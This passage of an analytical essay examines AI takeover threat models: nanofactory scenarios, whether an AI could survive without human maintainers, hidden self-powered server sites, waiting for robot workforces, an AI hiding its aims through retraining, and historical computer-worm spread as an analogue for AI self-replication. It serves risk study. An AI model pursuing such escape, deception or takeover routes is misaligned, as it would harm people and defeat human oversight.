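The two sides have argued longest about molecular nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in 1986, and Yudkowsky used it in 2022 to illustrate how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and gets someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory. The factory makes "diamondoid bacteria", machines that multiply in the open air, enter people's blood and strike everyone at once. If this worked, the AI would need only a few days of human help.

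Lee cites a scientific review, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), on the feasibility of such machines, but its finding was narrower than he suggests. The committee agreed that molecules can assemble themselves into materials and simple devices, because manufacturers already relied on this. It could not predict which chemical reactions factories that build complex objects from molecules would eventually manage, or how fast, accurately and efficiently those factories would run. Theorists had done the calculations, but there were hardly any experiments to check them against.

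Accuracy matters because simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes. If each part goes into place correctly 99.9 percent of the time, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 parts, about one in 22,000 does. Living cells check and repair their work, and a molecular factory would need to do something similar. The committee also noted that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and it recommended funding experiments. The Foresight Institute, which supports the technology, stressed that recommendation in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

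Some of those experiments took place in a project led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) traces the project in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*. Its first step was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one early simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, a result titotal finds hard to believe.

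The project's only experimental team, Philip Moriarty and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Theorists had spent years comparing tools for use on that surface, but the team could not see the atoms well enough to know whether they had moved any. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and had more success. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

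The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast humans do research. He guessed that the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory was about 50 percent, but only 5 percent for one made of diamond-like material. titotal answered that AIs working in secret would have to rely on people in ordinary laboratories, who work at human speed, or build an automated laboratory, which would also require people and probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo conceded that secrecy would make the work significantly harder, but he thought that AIs with an obedient nation working for them might set up an automated laboratory within a year or two, though both he and titotal admitted they were guessing.

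Moriarty's ten months are evidence both for and against the idea that experiments would slow a superintelligence. Nobody working from theory alone foresaw how hard the surface would be to image, and a superintelligence might not have either. But titotal also thinks the theorists might have produced something useful if they had studied silicon as well as diamond, and a better thinker might have studied both from the start. The AI might not use diamond at all. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that controlling single atoms takes something very much like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in living cells. Cells already build complicated things and copy themselves, so an AI in a hurry would probably start from biology, though it would then have to wait for the cells to grow.

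### What AI has sped up so far

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The copies worked almost 20,000 hours in total, which would take one person about ten years full-time. They searched sequences that biologists had spent decades collecting. Nobody yet knew what the system does when Hunt (2026) reported on the find in early October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Finding out takes new experiments.

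The 21 hours may also leave out some human thinking. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said a team there had already made essentially the same finding and had shared the unpublished work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Protein design shows the same split between fast thinking and slower laboratory work. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a chosen target, as many drugs do, and designing one from scratch has usually taken months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed binders in sessions of up to 48 hours, choosing where on each target to attach and running existing design software on a large bank of chips. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests protein designs, rated Claude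 at least as good as an expert at running the design tools, but added that AI cannot yet cure every disease. Somebody then had to make the molecules and measure them. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude interpreted two sets of raw instrument files from a contract laboratory in 23 and 19 minutes.

Laboratories where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out could shorten the experimental stage. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported that one such laboratory had gathered at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method, which waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new laboratory kept changing the mixture and measured it as it flowed past. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing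 an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Each round averaged about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could manage with a pipette.

These results suggest that the physical part of a project can be shortened. However, they come from work that is unusually easy to automate, with small amounts of liquid and fast reactions. Collecting more data also does not shorten a project by the same factor, because the next round of experiments may still have to wait for a delivery or a repair.

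### Which harms need new technology

Experiments and construction slow a harm down only if it requires something that does not exist yet, such as nanomachines or a new kind of weapon. An AI that wanted to replace human workers would need many more robots, and better ones, than anyone has built. Projects like these would probably take months or years of physical work even with very fast thinking, unless the AI found a way to do most of it in parallel, but an estimate of thirty years is much harder to defend.

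An engineered virus falls in between. The tools and laboratories of molecular biology already exist, but it is hard to calculate how a new virus would spread among people, and tests take time and may attract attention. An AI that used a known disease would have less to find out.

Many other harms, such as stealing money, deceiving people, blackmailing them and breaking into computers, require skill but no new inventions. Testing a program is also fast, because the AI can run it, see it fail and try again within seconds. In terms of Amdahl's law, faster thinking can speed up close to 100 percent of the work in such cases.

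*Contra EY* acknowledges that some disasters need no new technology, such as tricking a government into believing that an enemy is about to launch nuclear missiles. It argues that an AI would add only somewhat to such dangers, since humans could already cause them. One reader objects that a person can also calculate a million digits of pi by hand. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage a little, since calculating pi doesn't involve deceiving anyone. But if the trick worked, the AI would not have to build any weapons, because governments have already spent decades building the warheads. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

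## Could an AI keep running without the people who maintain its machines?

An AI that tricked a government into launching nuclear missiles would put itself at risk. The war would wreck power stations and kill many of the people who run them, so the AI's computers would soon lose electricity.

In Understanding AI, under the heading "AI needs us more than we need it", Lee considers Bostrom's scenario of a virus that wipes out humanity. Even if the virus worked, he argues, the AI would have nobody to keep its data centers going. Electricity, phone networks and online platforms depend on large staffs who are constantly fixing them, Lee writes, though people tend to think of these services as automatic. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he expects the internet would quickly stop working, along with any superintelligence connected to it.

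Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An AI runs only while its computers have electricity, cooling and working parts.
2. People provide all of these, and robots cannot yet take over from them.
3. So an AI that killed or crippled humanity would soon stop running.
4. An AI needs to keep running to achieve its goal, so it has a strong reason not to kill or cripple humanity.

Koçak and colleagues found a different version in their podcast interviews. One guest argued that AI systems are not robust, meaning they cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before robustness does. On this view, if such an AI brought down civilization, it would die out and some people would survive. Even among the optimists, only one guest made this argument, while ten argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

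Lee's version protects people only if the AI understands that it needs them and cares about continuing to run. The podcast guest's version applies even to a reckless AI, but it protects only against extinction, because billions of people could die before the computers stopped.

### What the machines need

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and that amount has grown since. The largest AI sites now draw close to a gigawatt each, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces.

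If the grid failed, a typical data center's backup generators would have fuel for a day or two. How soon the grid would fail without its staff depends on the power source. A coal plant needs regular fuel deliveries, and a nuclear reactor is designed to shut itself down when something goes wrong. Dams and solar farms could keep producing power for longer, but people would still have to balance supply against demand and repair lines after storms.

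The chips also fail. Meta reported in 2024 that training one of its models on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of those faults had permanently ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, and half would be gone after a little over seven years. Many such faults are temporary, so the real losses were probably smaller. Companies usually spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips make old ones uneconomic, but an AI that only wanted to survive could keep using the old ones.

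Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping them powered. One company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. It prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Lee says a single chip plant costs billions of dollars. He also quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says modern industry needs tools ranging in size from an oil refinery to an electron microscope, and that each relies on "another layer of tools below them". Without human workers, an AI would therefore need robots in mines, chemical works and machine shops as well as in its data center, or a large stock of spare chips.

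### RAND's study of extinction

The need for maintenance is one of the main findings of RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The team examined three threats and asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They did not estimate a probability.

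- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
- **Disease.** A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.
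- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and that is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. An AI would have to arrange the manufacture without anyone finding out.

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control key systems, be able to deceive people, and survive and operate without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that it would fail if it didn't meet all four conditions.

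Maintenance matters most in the disease scenario. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers considered an AI that uses drones to spray a virus on people. They expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", so the AI could not hunt for survivors. They could not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out.

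An AI's dependence on maintainers offers less protection against greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet after the last data center shut down. The minimum capabilities The Sociable reports for this scenario do not include operating without maintainers. The AI would still need people or robots to run the chemical plants until it had enough gas. If it released the gas gradually, society might break down and production stop before the total was high enough. But if it stockpiled the gas and released it all at once, it might not need to keep running after its victims died. The RAND team thought this scenario might disprove its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

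### Taking control and keeping people at work

Lee assumes that a takeover would kill or cripple the people the AI needs. The Existential Risk Observatory disagrees in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that an AI could gain control of the world first and decide what to do with people later. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext. The AI would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

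An AI that depended on people to maintain its machines would have good reason to keep them working, and it might get more out of them than their current employers do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe an economy in which AI directs human labor. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that the AI could watch them and advise them from moment to moment. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and companies three times as productive, and perhaps twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over the office jobs. The note is about economic growth, but an AI that had seized power could use the same methods.

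If an AI needs workers, those workers have some power over it. The people who run a power station, for example, can switch it off. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a similar point about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers and have had to answer to them partly for that reason. However, many dictators have ruled for decades while depending on people who disliked them. The workers would have to know what they were serving and act together, and switching off the electricity would also cut off their own hospitals and water pumps.

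So people would not necessarily be in charge of an AI that needs them. This is a serious problem for Lee's argument, but it does not explain how the AI would gain control, and the Observatory's point about having plenty of time applies only after it has done so.

### Keeping a small set of machines running

An AI could prepare a hidden site with its own power supply, spare parts and a few robots or loyal helpers. It might then keep running even if it let everything else fail, including the electricity grid and the internet.

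A well-stocked site could probably run for years without outside supplies. Power is the easiest thing to supply. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their rated power over a year, so the site would need panels rated at about 50 kilowatts, roughly the area of a tennis court, plus batteries for nights and cloudy weeks. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, as in the pessimistic reading of Meta's figures, eight chips would need about 0.7 replacements a year. At that rate, fifty spares would last almost seventy years, but the batteries, fans and power supplies would wear out well before then. The largest models would also need more than one server.

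An AI that survived in this way would lose most of its power. One server can run only a few copies of a large model, whereas the country of geniuses Amodei imagines has millions. The AI would also have lost the factories, laboratories and helpers that made it dangerous. Lee gives the example of a modern person sent back 100,000 years, who could not use their knowledge of weapons to dominate a Neanderthal tribe because they would starve or be killed before they could make a gun. Similarly, an AI in a bunker would know how to make chips but would have almost none of the tools, and it would use up its spare parts while trying to build them.

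The hidden site is therefore a good answer to the claim that every AI would stop running if civilization collapsed. It would be of little use to the drug-research AI, which needs as much computing power as possible and would be giving up a world full of data centers for one server.

### Goals that do not require survival

The last step of Lee's argument assumes that the AI has to keep running to get what it wants, which is not true of every goal. The doomsday cultist's AI could do exactly as its user asked and stop working a week later. An AI that wanted a permanent change, such as a hotter planet, could accept its own shutdown to achieve it. An AI might also underestimate how much it depends on people. Human leaders have started wars that destroyed their own states, and a very capable AI could misjudge a situation that has never occurred.

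People who worry about misaligned AI usually argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot pursue the goal afterward. By the same reasoning, the AI has a motive to protect the people who keep it running, which supports Lee. This reasoning applies best to open-ended goals, such as acquiring computing power, and much less to a task that stays done once completed.

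The podcast guest's argument does not depend on the AI's motives. Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would stop when its power went out, and any survivors out of its reach would be safe from it, though not from anything it had already released.

### Waiting for robots

Robots cannot take over from human maintenance workers today, but an AI could wait until they can. People are already building robots for their own reasons, so the AI would not have to do much. RAND warns that there may one day be millions of robots that a software update could turn into bodies for hostile AIs. Lee himself agrees that a takeover would become more plausible once robots did a large share of physical work.

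Current robots are a long way from being able to maintain an AI's machines without people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Most were single-task machines. About 2 million were at work in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and nearly half of those moved goods.

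Humanoid robots are closer to what an AI would need, because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they consider that trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, since today's humanoids can do little useful work.

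Parts and factories would limit how fast production of humanoid robots could grow. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build more robots.

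### How fast robots could build robots

Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate the effect of robots that build robots. They have in mind a large set of factories and machines that together can make everything in the set, rather than a single machine that copies itself. They assume today's physical technology but plenty of cheap AI to control it, and they estimate the doubling time in two ways.

By one estimate, US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into more buildings and equipment, their total value would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

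The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. If a $100,000 humanoid did the work of a $40,000-a-year laborer, but around the clock and twice as productively, its work would be worth $240,000 a year and it would pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making a robot.

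Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the end of their appendix gives "a few years". By their count, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They expect doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience, and think doublings could eventually take days or weeks. They base the estimate of days or weeks on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply, which is weak evidence about factories.

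The doubling time makes a large difference to how long an AI would have to wait. If the number of robots doubles every *d* years, the time needed to get from a stock of *A* to a workforce of *B* is

t = d × log₂(B/A)

Suppose 100,000 humanoid robots exist today, a generous round number, and the AI needs 100 million to run its power plants, mines and factories. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The target is a guess, so the table also includes a workforce of 10 million.

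| Doubling time | To reach 10 million robots | To reach 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 6 years | 40 years | 60 years |

Cutting the target by 90 percent shortens the time by only a third, while a faster doubling time shortens it by more than 80 percent. Reaching the target would still not be enough if the robots could not repair a power line or run a chip plant. The one-year doubling time applies only once robots can do essentially all physical work, so the ten years would not start until then.

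Binder reaches a similar doubling time with a more detailed method. He takes US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. His more aggressive calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows for cheaper production methods and gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

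But an AI would not start with an automated economy. Binder estimates that if AI able to do human work at a competitive cost arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. A commenter on the repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the analyses calculate how fast an economy could grow if nothing got in the way.

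Fast growth is also easier to achieve than independence from people. Binder argues that a few tasks robots cannot do would hardly slow the expansion at first. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people could leave the other nineteen tasks and do that one. But if an AI got rid of people, nobody would be left to do that task, and even a fast-growing economy that was 95 percent automated could collapse.

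Chip production could be one of the last things to automate. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* had assumed that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, but on reflection doubted that they would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder's tables may be of little use for judging how hard it would be to automate the newest chip plants, because they describe American industry in 2017, when Nvidia's most advanced AI chips came from Taiwan.

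Waiting is risky for an AI that is hiding its aims. The drug-research AI might have to hide them for ten years or more while its owner tests it, retrains it and perhaps replaces it with a newer model that has different aims. Waiting would be less risky for an AI that had already escaped, or that expected its successors to share its aims.

For now, an AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill the people who run its machines. That reason would probably hold for at least several years after robots became able to do the work, because someone would still have to build enough of them. But this reason would not stop the AI from robbing, deceiving or ruling people, and it could kill a great many people without losing the workforce it needs. Survivors of the Black Death kept farming even though the plague had killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population.

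## How fast have worms, epidemics and invasive species spread?

An AI that needs people to maintain its machines can still take over more of them. In the earlier example, copies of the drug-research AI doubled daily and filled a million computers in about twenty days. No AI has spread like that, but simpler things have. A computer worm is software that spreads on its own by putting copies of itself on other computers, and researchers have measured several worms closely enough to compare their growth with that example. Epidemics and invasive animals spread in a similar way, but more slowly.

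### The logistic model

One equation describes the basic pattern. Let *i* be the infected share of the vulnerable population, which means all the computers or organisms that a given replicator is able to infect. Then

di/dt = K i(1 − i)

The left side is the rate at which the infected share grows at time *t*. *K* is the number of new victims that one infected computer finds per unit of time at the start, when every vulnerable computer it finds is still clean. The factor *i* appears because every infected computer spreads the worm, so twice as many spread it twice as fast. The factor 1 − *i* is the share that is still clean. Once the worm is on half of the vulnerable computers, half of those that each copy finds are already infected, so each copy gains only *K*/2 new victims per unit of time.

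While *i* is tiny, 1 − *i* is almost 1, and the growth is exponential. The number of infections then doubles every

ln 2 / K

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. Later the growth levels off because hardly anything is left to infect. New infections come fastest at the halfway point, when the replicator adds a quarter of *K* times the whole population per unit of time.

The drug-research AI example did not include the leveling off. If the number of copies doubles daily at first, *K* is 0.69 per day, and the AI holds half of the million computers after 20 days, 90 percent after 23 and 99 percent after 27. Including the leveling off therefore adds about a week to the estimate, which matters much less than whether each doubling takes one day or thirty.

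In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) applied this equation to worms. They assumed that the vulnerable population stays fixed, so nobody repairs a computer while the worm spreads. They also assumed that all infected computers are equally fast, pick their targets at random and stay infected. No real worm meets all these conditions.

*K* can depend on the size of the vulnerable population, which does not appear in the equation itself. A worm that guesses addresses at random takes longer to find each victim when victims are rare. Scarce hardware would therefore slow an AI more than the earlier example suggested, because that example kept the doubling time at one day even when only a thousand computers had enough memory for the model. If an AI found computers by guessing, each doubling would take a thousand times longer with a thousand suitable computers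 than with a million, so it would need a better way to search.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely over the internet on the evening of November 2, 1988. The worm reached a machine at MIT within about an hour, Stanford by nine and Berkeley soon after ten, according to the chronology in Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). It broke into computers through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords, and at some sites it guessed more than half of the passwords.

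The worm could run on only two types of computer. About 60,000 computers were on the internet, and Spafford says under 5 percent were affected, which would be fewer than 3,000. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, puts the number at up to 6,000.

Administrators noticed the worm because it kept infecting the same computers. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, but one copy in seven skipped the check, and the check often failed anyway. Copies piled up until the computers became extremely slow. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, consider this flaw critical to the worm's failure.

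Programmers at Berkeley had their first countermeasures ready in less than 12 hours. The countermeasures went out by email, but many sites had shut off their mail to keep the worm out, which delayed some critical messages by as much as 20 hours. According to GAO, university experts still cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

### Code Red

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. A security company announced the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and spread slowly, because every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly reached computers that earlier copies had already tried. On July 19 somebody released a version that chose addresses at random. It infected 359,104 computers in about 13 hours, according to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*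 (Moore and Shannon, 2001).

Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of 1.8 per hour fitted the outbreak well, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. With that value, the model predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports a measured peak of just over 2,000, which is close for such a simple equation.

The outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time, and start flooding the White House website with traffic. The worm's author had used the site's numeric address instead of its name, which made the flood easy to avoid. Moore and Shannon write that the internet "dodged a bullet", because the worm could just as easily have erased hard drives.

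The worm survived on some infected computers whose clocks had the wrong date until August 1, when its program allowed it to spread again. This time *K* was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable computers had fallen to a little under 40 percent of its earlier level as people installed the patch. That is hard to reconcile with Moore and colleagues' count of about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the new outbreak, 77 percent of the July figure. By either estimate, many owners had still not installed a patch that had been available for five weeks, even after an outbreak that made the news.

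### Slammer

The Slammer worm spread much faster. It began shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday, January 25, 2003, exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A patch had been available for six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses and believe the true number was higher.

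The difference in speed came from how the two worms contacted other computers. Code Red opened a connection to each address and waited for an answer, so each copy tried only about 11 addresses a second. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

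At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have grown from one infected computer to 75,000 in 16.2 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. The logistic model, in which growth levels off, takes only slightly longer, reaching 90 percent infection after 2.7 minutes. Something other than this leveling off must explain why Slammer took longer.

The worm's growth slowed because its copies ran short of bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. If 75,000 copies had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, they would have made 300 million attempts a second. The measured total peaked at about 55 million a second after roughly three minutes, because the copies were jamming the connections they shared. From then on, each newly infected computer added little to the total, so the growth was no longer exponential.

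The worm had about 4.3 billion possible addresses to try. At 55 million random attempts a second, it should have needed only about three more minutes to try 90 percent of them, but Moore and colleagues estimate a little over ten. Packets lost on congested connections may explain part of the gap, and so may two mistakes in the worm's random-number generator, which made each copy cycle through a limited set of addresses. Ten minutes is also an upper bound. The team thinks most infections happened in the first few minutes, but could not determine the exact timing from its monitors.

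Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for *K* = 7 per minute, but the correct value is ln 2 / *K*, or 5.9 seconds. Their figure matches 1/*K*, the time in which the number of infections grows by a factor of 2.7. They also give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, and the same error may explain why this differs from the 23 minutes above.

The scanning rate gives a rough check on the doubling time. With 75,000 vulnerable computers among 4.3 billion addresses, a copy of Slammer that tried 4,000 addresses a second would find a victim about every 14 seconds, so the number of infected computers would double every 10 seconds. If more computers were vulnerable, the doubling time would be shorter. Slammer therefore probably doubled every six to ten seconds. At any speed in that range, it would have infected nearly every vulnerable computer within about three minutes if the connections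 had not jammed.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every computer it could infect. Slammer's author, whom nobody has identified, gave it no instructions to do damage, yet the congestion alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call center near Seattle.

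Slammer spread far faster than Code Red because of how it traveled, but it infected about a fifth as many computers because fewer people ran the software it exploited.

### Why large worms became rarer

In the early 2000s, a single person with modest skills could cause a worldwide outbreak. One person wrote ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, in an estimated two weeks, and it reached about 50 million computers. It spread only when people opened an attachment that looked like a love letter.

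Outbreaks like these have since become much less common. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004 and only four from later years. The list includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that someone publicly claimed had caused more than $800 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti distrust many of those claims but see no reason why the exaggeration would have changed over time, so they believe the decline is real.

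Better defenses are the main explanation. Most of the early worms traveled by email, and in 2003 Microsoft and others began filtering email on a large scale. That year Microsoft also started releasing patches on a regular schedule, citing worms as the reason. A year later it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 percent. The same version came with a firewall switched on, which blocked most unexpected connections from outside.

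These changes made worms harder to write. One study found that the average malicious program took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and about ten in 2018. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part is now the "elite exploit", their term for a way into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control.

The attackers' motives also affected how much harm worms did. The group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, gained control of about 10 million computers but never used them for a major attack because it feared prosecution. Criminals who want money usually prefer an infection that nobody notices.

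### Worms since 2016

Both of the large worms of 2017 used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had created. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it that April. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many organizations had not installed it.

WannaCry, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to North Korea, began spreading on May 12. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw the address in the code and registered it, without knowing that this would stop the worm. By then, the worm had been spreading for seven hours and had infected about 230,000 computers.

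NotPetya followed on June 27. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread through company networks using stolen passwords and the leaked exploit. By one journalist's account, it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it reached about 670,000 computers and cost around $10 billion, ten times their estimate for WannaCry.

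NotPetya searched for victims inside networks it had already entered, not across the whole internet, so it spread abroad mainly through companies with offices in Ukraine. It also made computers unusable, usually within about an hour, after which they could not pass it on.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is an exception to the decline in worms written by individuals. Three young Americans wrote it to infect internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It needed no sophisticated exploit, because a list of about 60 user names and passwords was enough to log in to devices whose owners had never changed the factory-set passwords. Researchers who later traced the outbreak found that Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling every 75 minutes on average, and peaked at around 600,000.

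Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device was soon infected again unless the owner changed the password. Mirai's creators published the code that September, and copycats began competing for the same devices. The FBI caught the creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017, but descendants of Mirai were still spreading years later. The case supports the view that better defenses caused the decline, since these devices had almost none of the protections that Windows had gained.

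The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread through npm, a public library of ready-made pieces of JavaScript code called packages, rather than by searching for vulnerable addresses. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found the keys to the programmer's own packages, it published infected versions of them, which other programmers then installed. It infected more than 500 packages before npm's operator removed them. A second version in November spread further and posted stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public code collections.

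npm's operators could delete every infected package from one place, which nobody could have done with Slammer. But a patch would not have helped, because the npm worm used programmers' real keys and the ordinary process for publishing software.

### COVID-19 and the transport network

A person infected with the virus that causes COVID-19 typically passed it on about five days after catching it. An early study of patients in Wuhan, China, where the outbreak began, estimated that the number of cases doubled every 7.4 days. In much of Europe, recorded cases were doubling about every three days in March 2020, though increased testing explains part of that growth.

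Airplanes and trains determined how soon each new city got its first COVID-19 cases, but did little to shorten the doubling time within a city. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on January 13, 2020, in a traveler from Wuhan. By the time the authorities closed Wuhan ten days later, about five million people had left, according to its mayor. The Black Death moved across Europe at a few kilometers a day, because people and goods traveled by foot, cart and ship.

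Distance on a map is a poor guide to when an epidemic carried by air travelers will reach a country. In 2013 Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing reanalyzed the spread of SARS and the 2009 influenza. The order in which countries reported cases looked haphazard on an ordinary map. It became regular when they measured distance by the number of air passengers, counting cities with more passengers traveling between them as closer.

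Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because the virus had already reached other cities. They estimated that it also cut the number of cases exported to other countries by almost 80 percent until mid-February. Cutting arrivals by 80 percent delays exponential growth by 2.3 doublings, which is a week if cases double every three days but would have been only about twenty seconds for the Slammer worm.

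A large international study estimated that about 44 percent of the world's population had caught the COVID-19 virus by November 2021, almost two years after it appeared. If infections had kept doubling every three days, one case would have become eight billion in 99 days. The spread slowed because people stayed at home, governments closed schools and businesses, and later vaccines and past infections protected many of those who were exposed. The Slammer worm spread too fast for computer owners to respond in similar ways.

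### Rabbits in Australia

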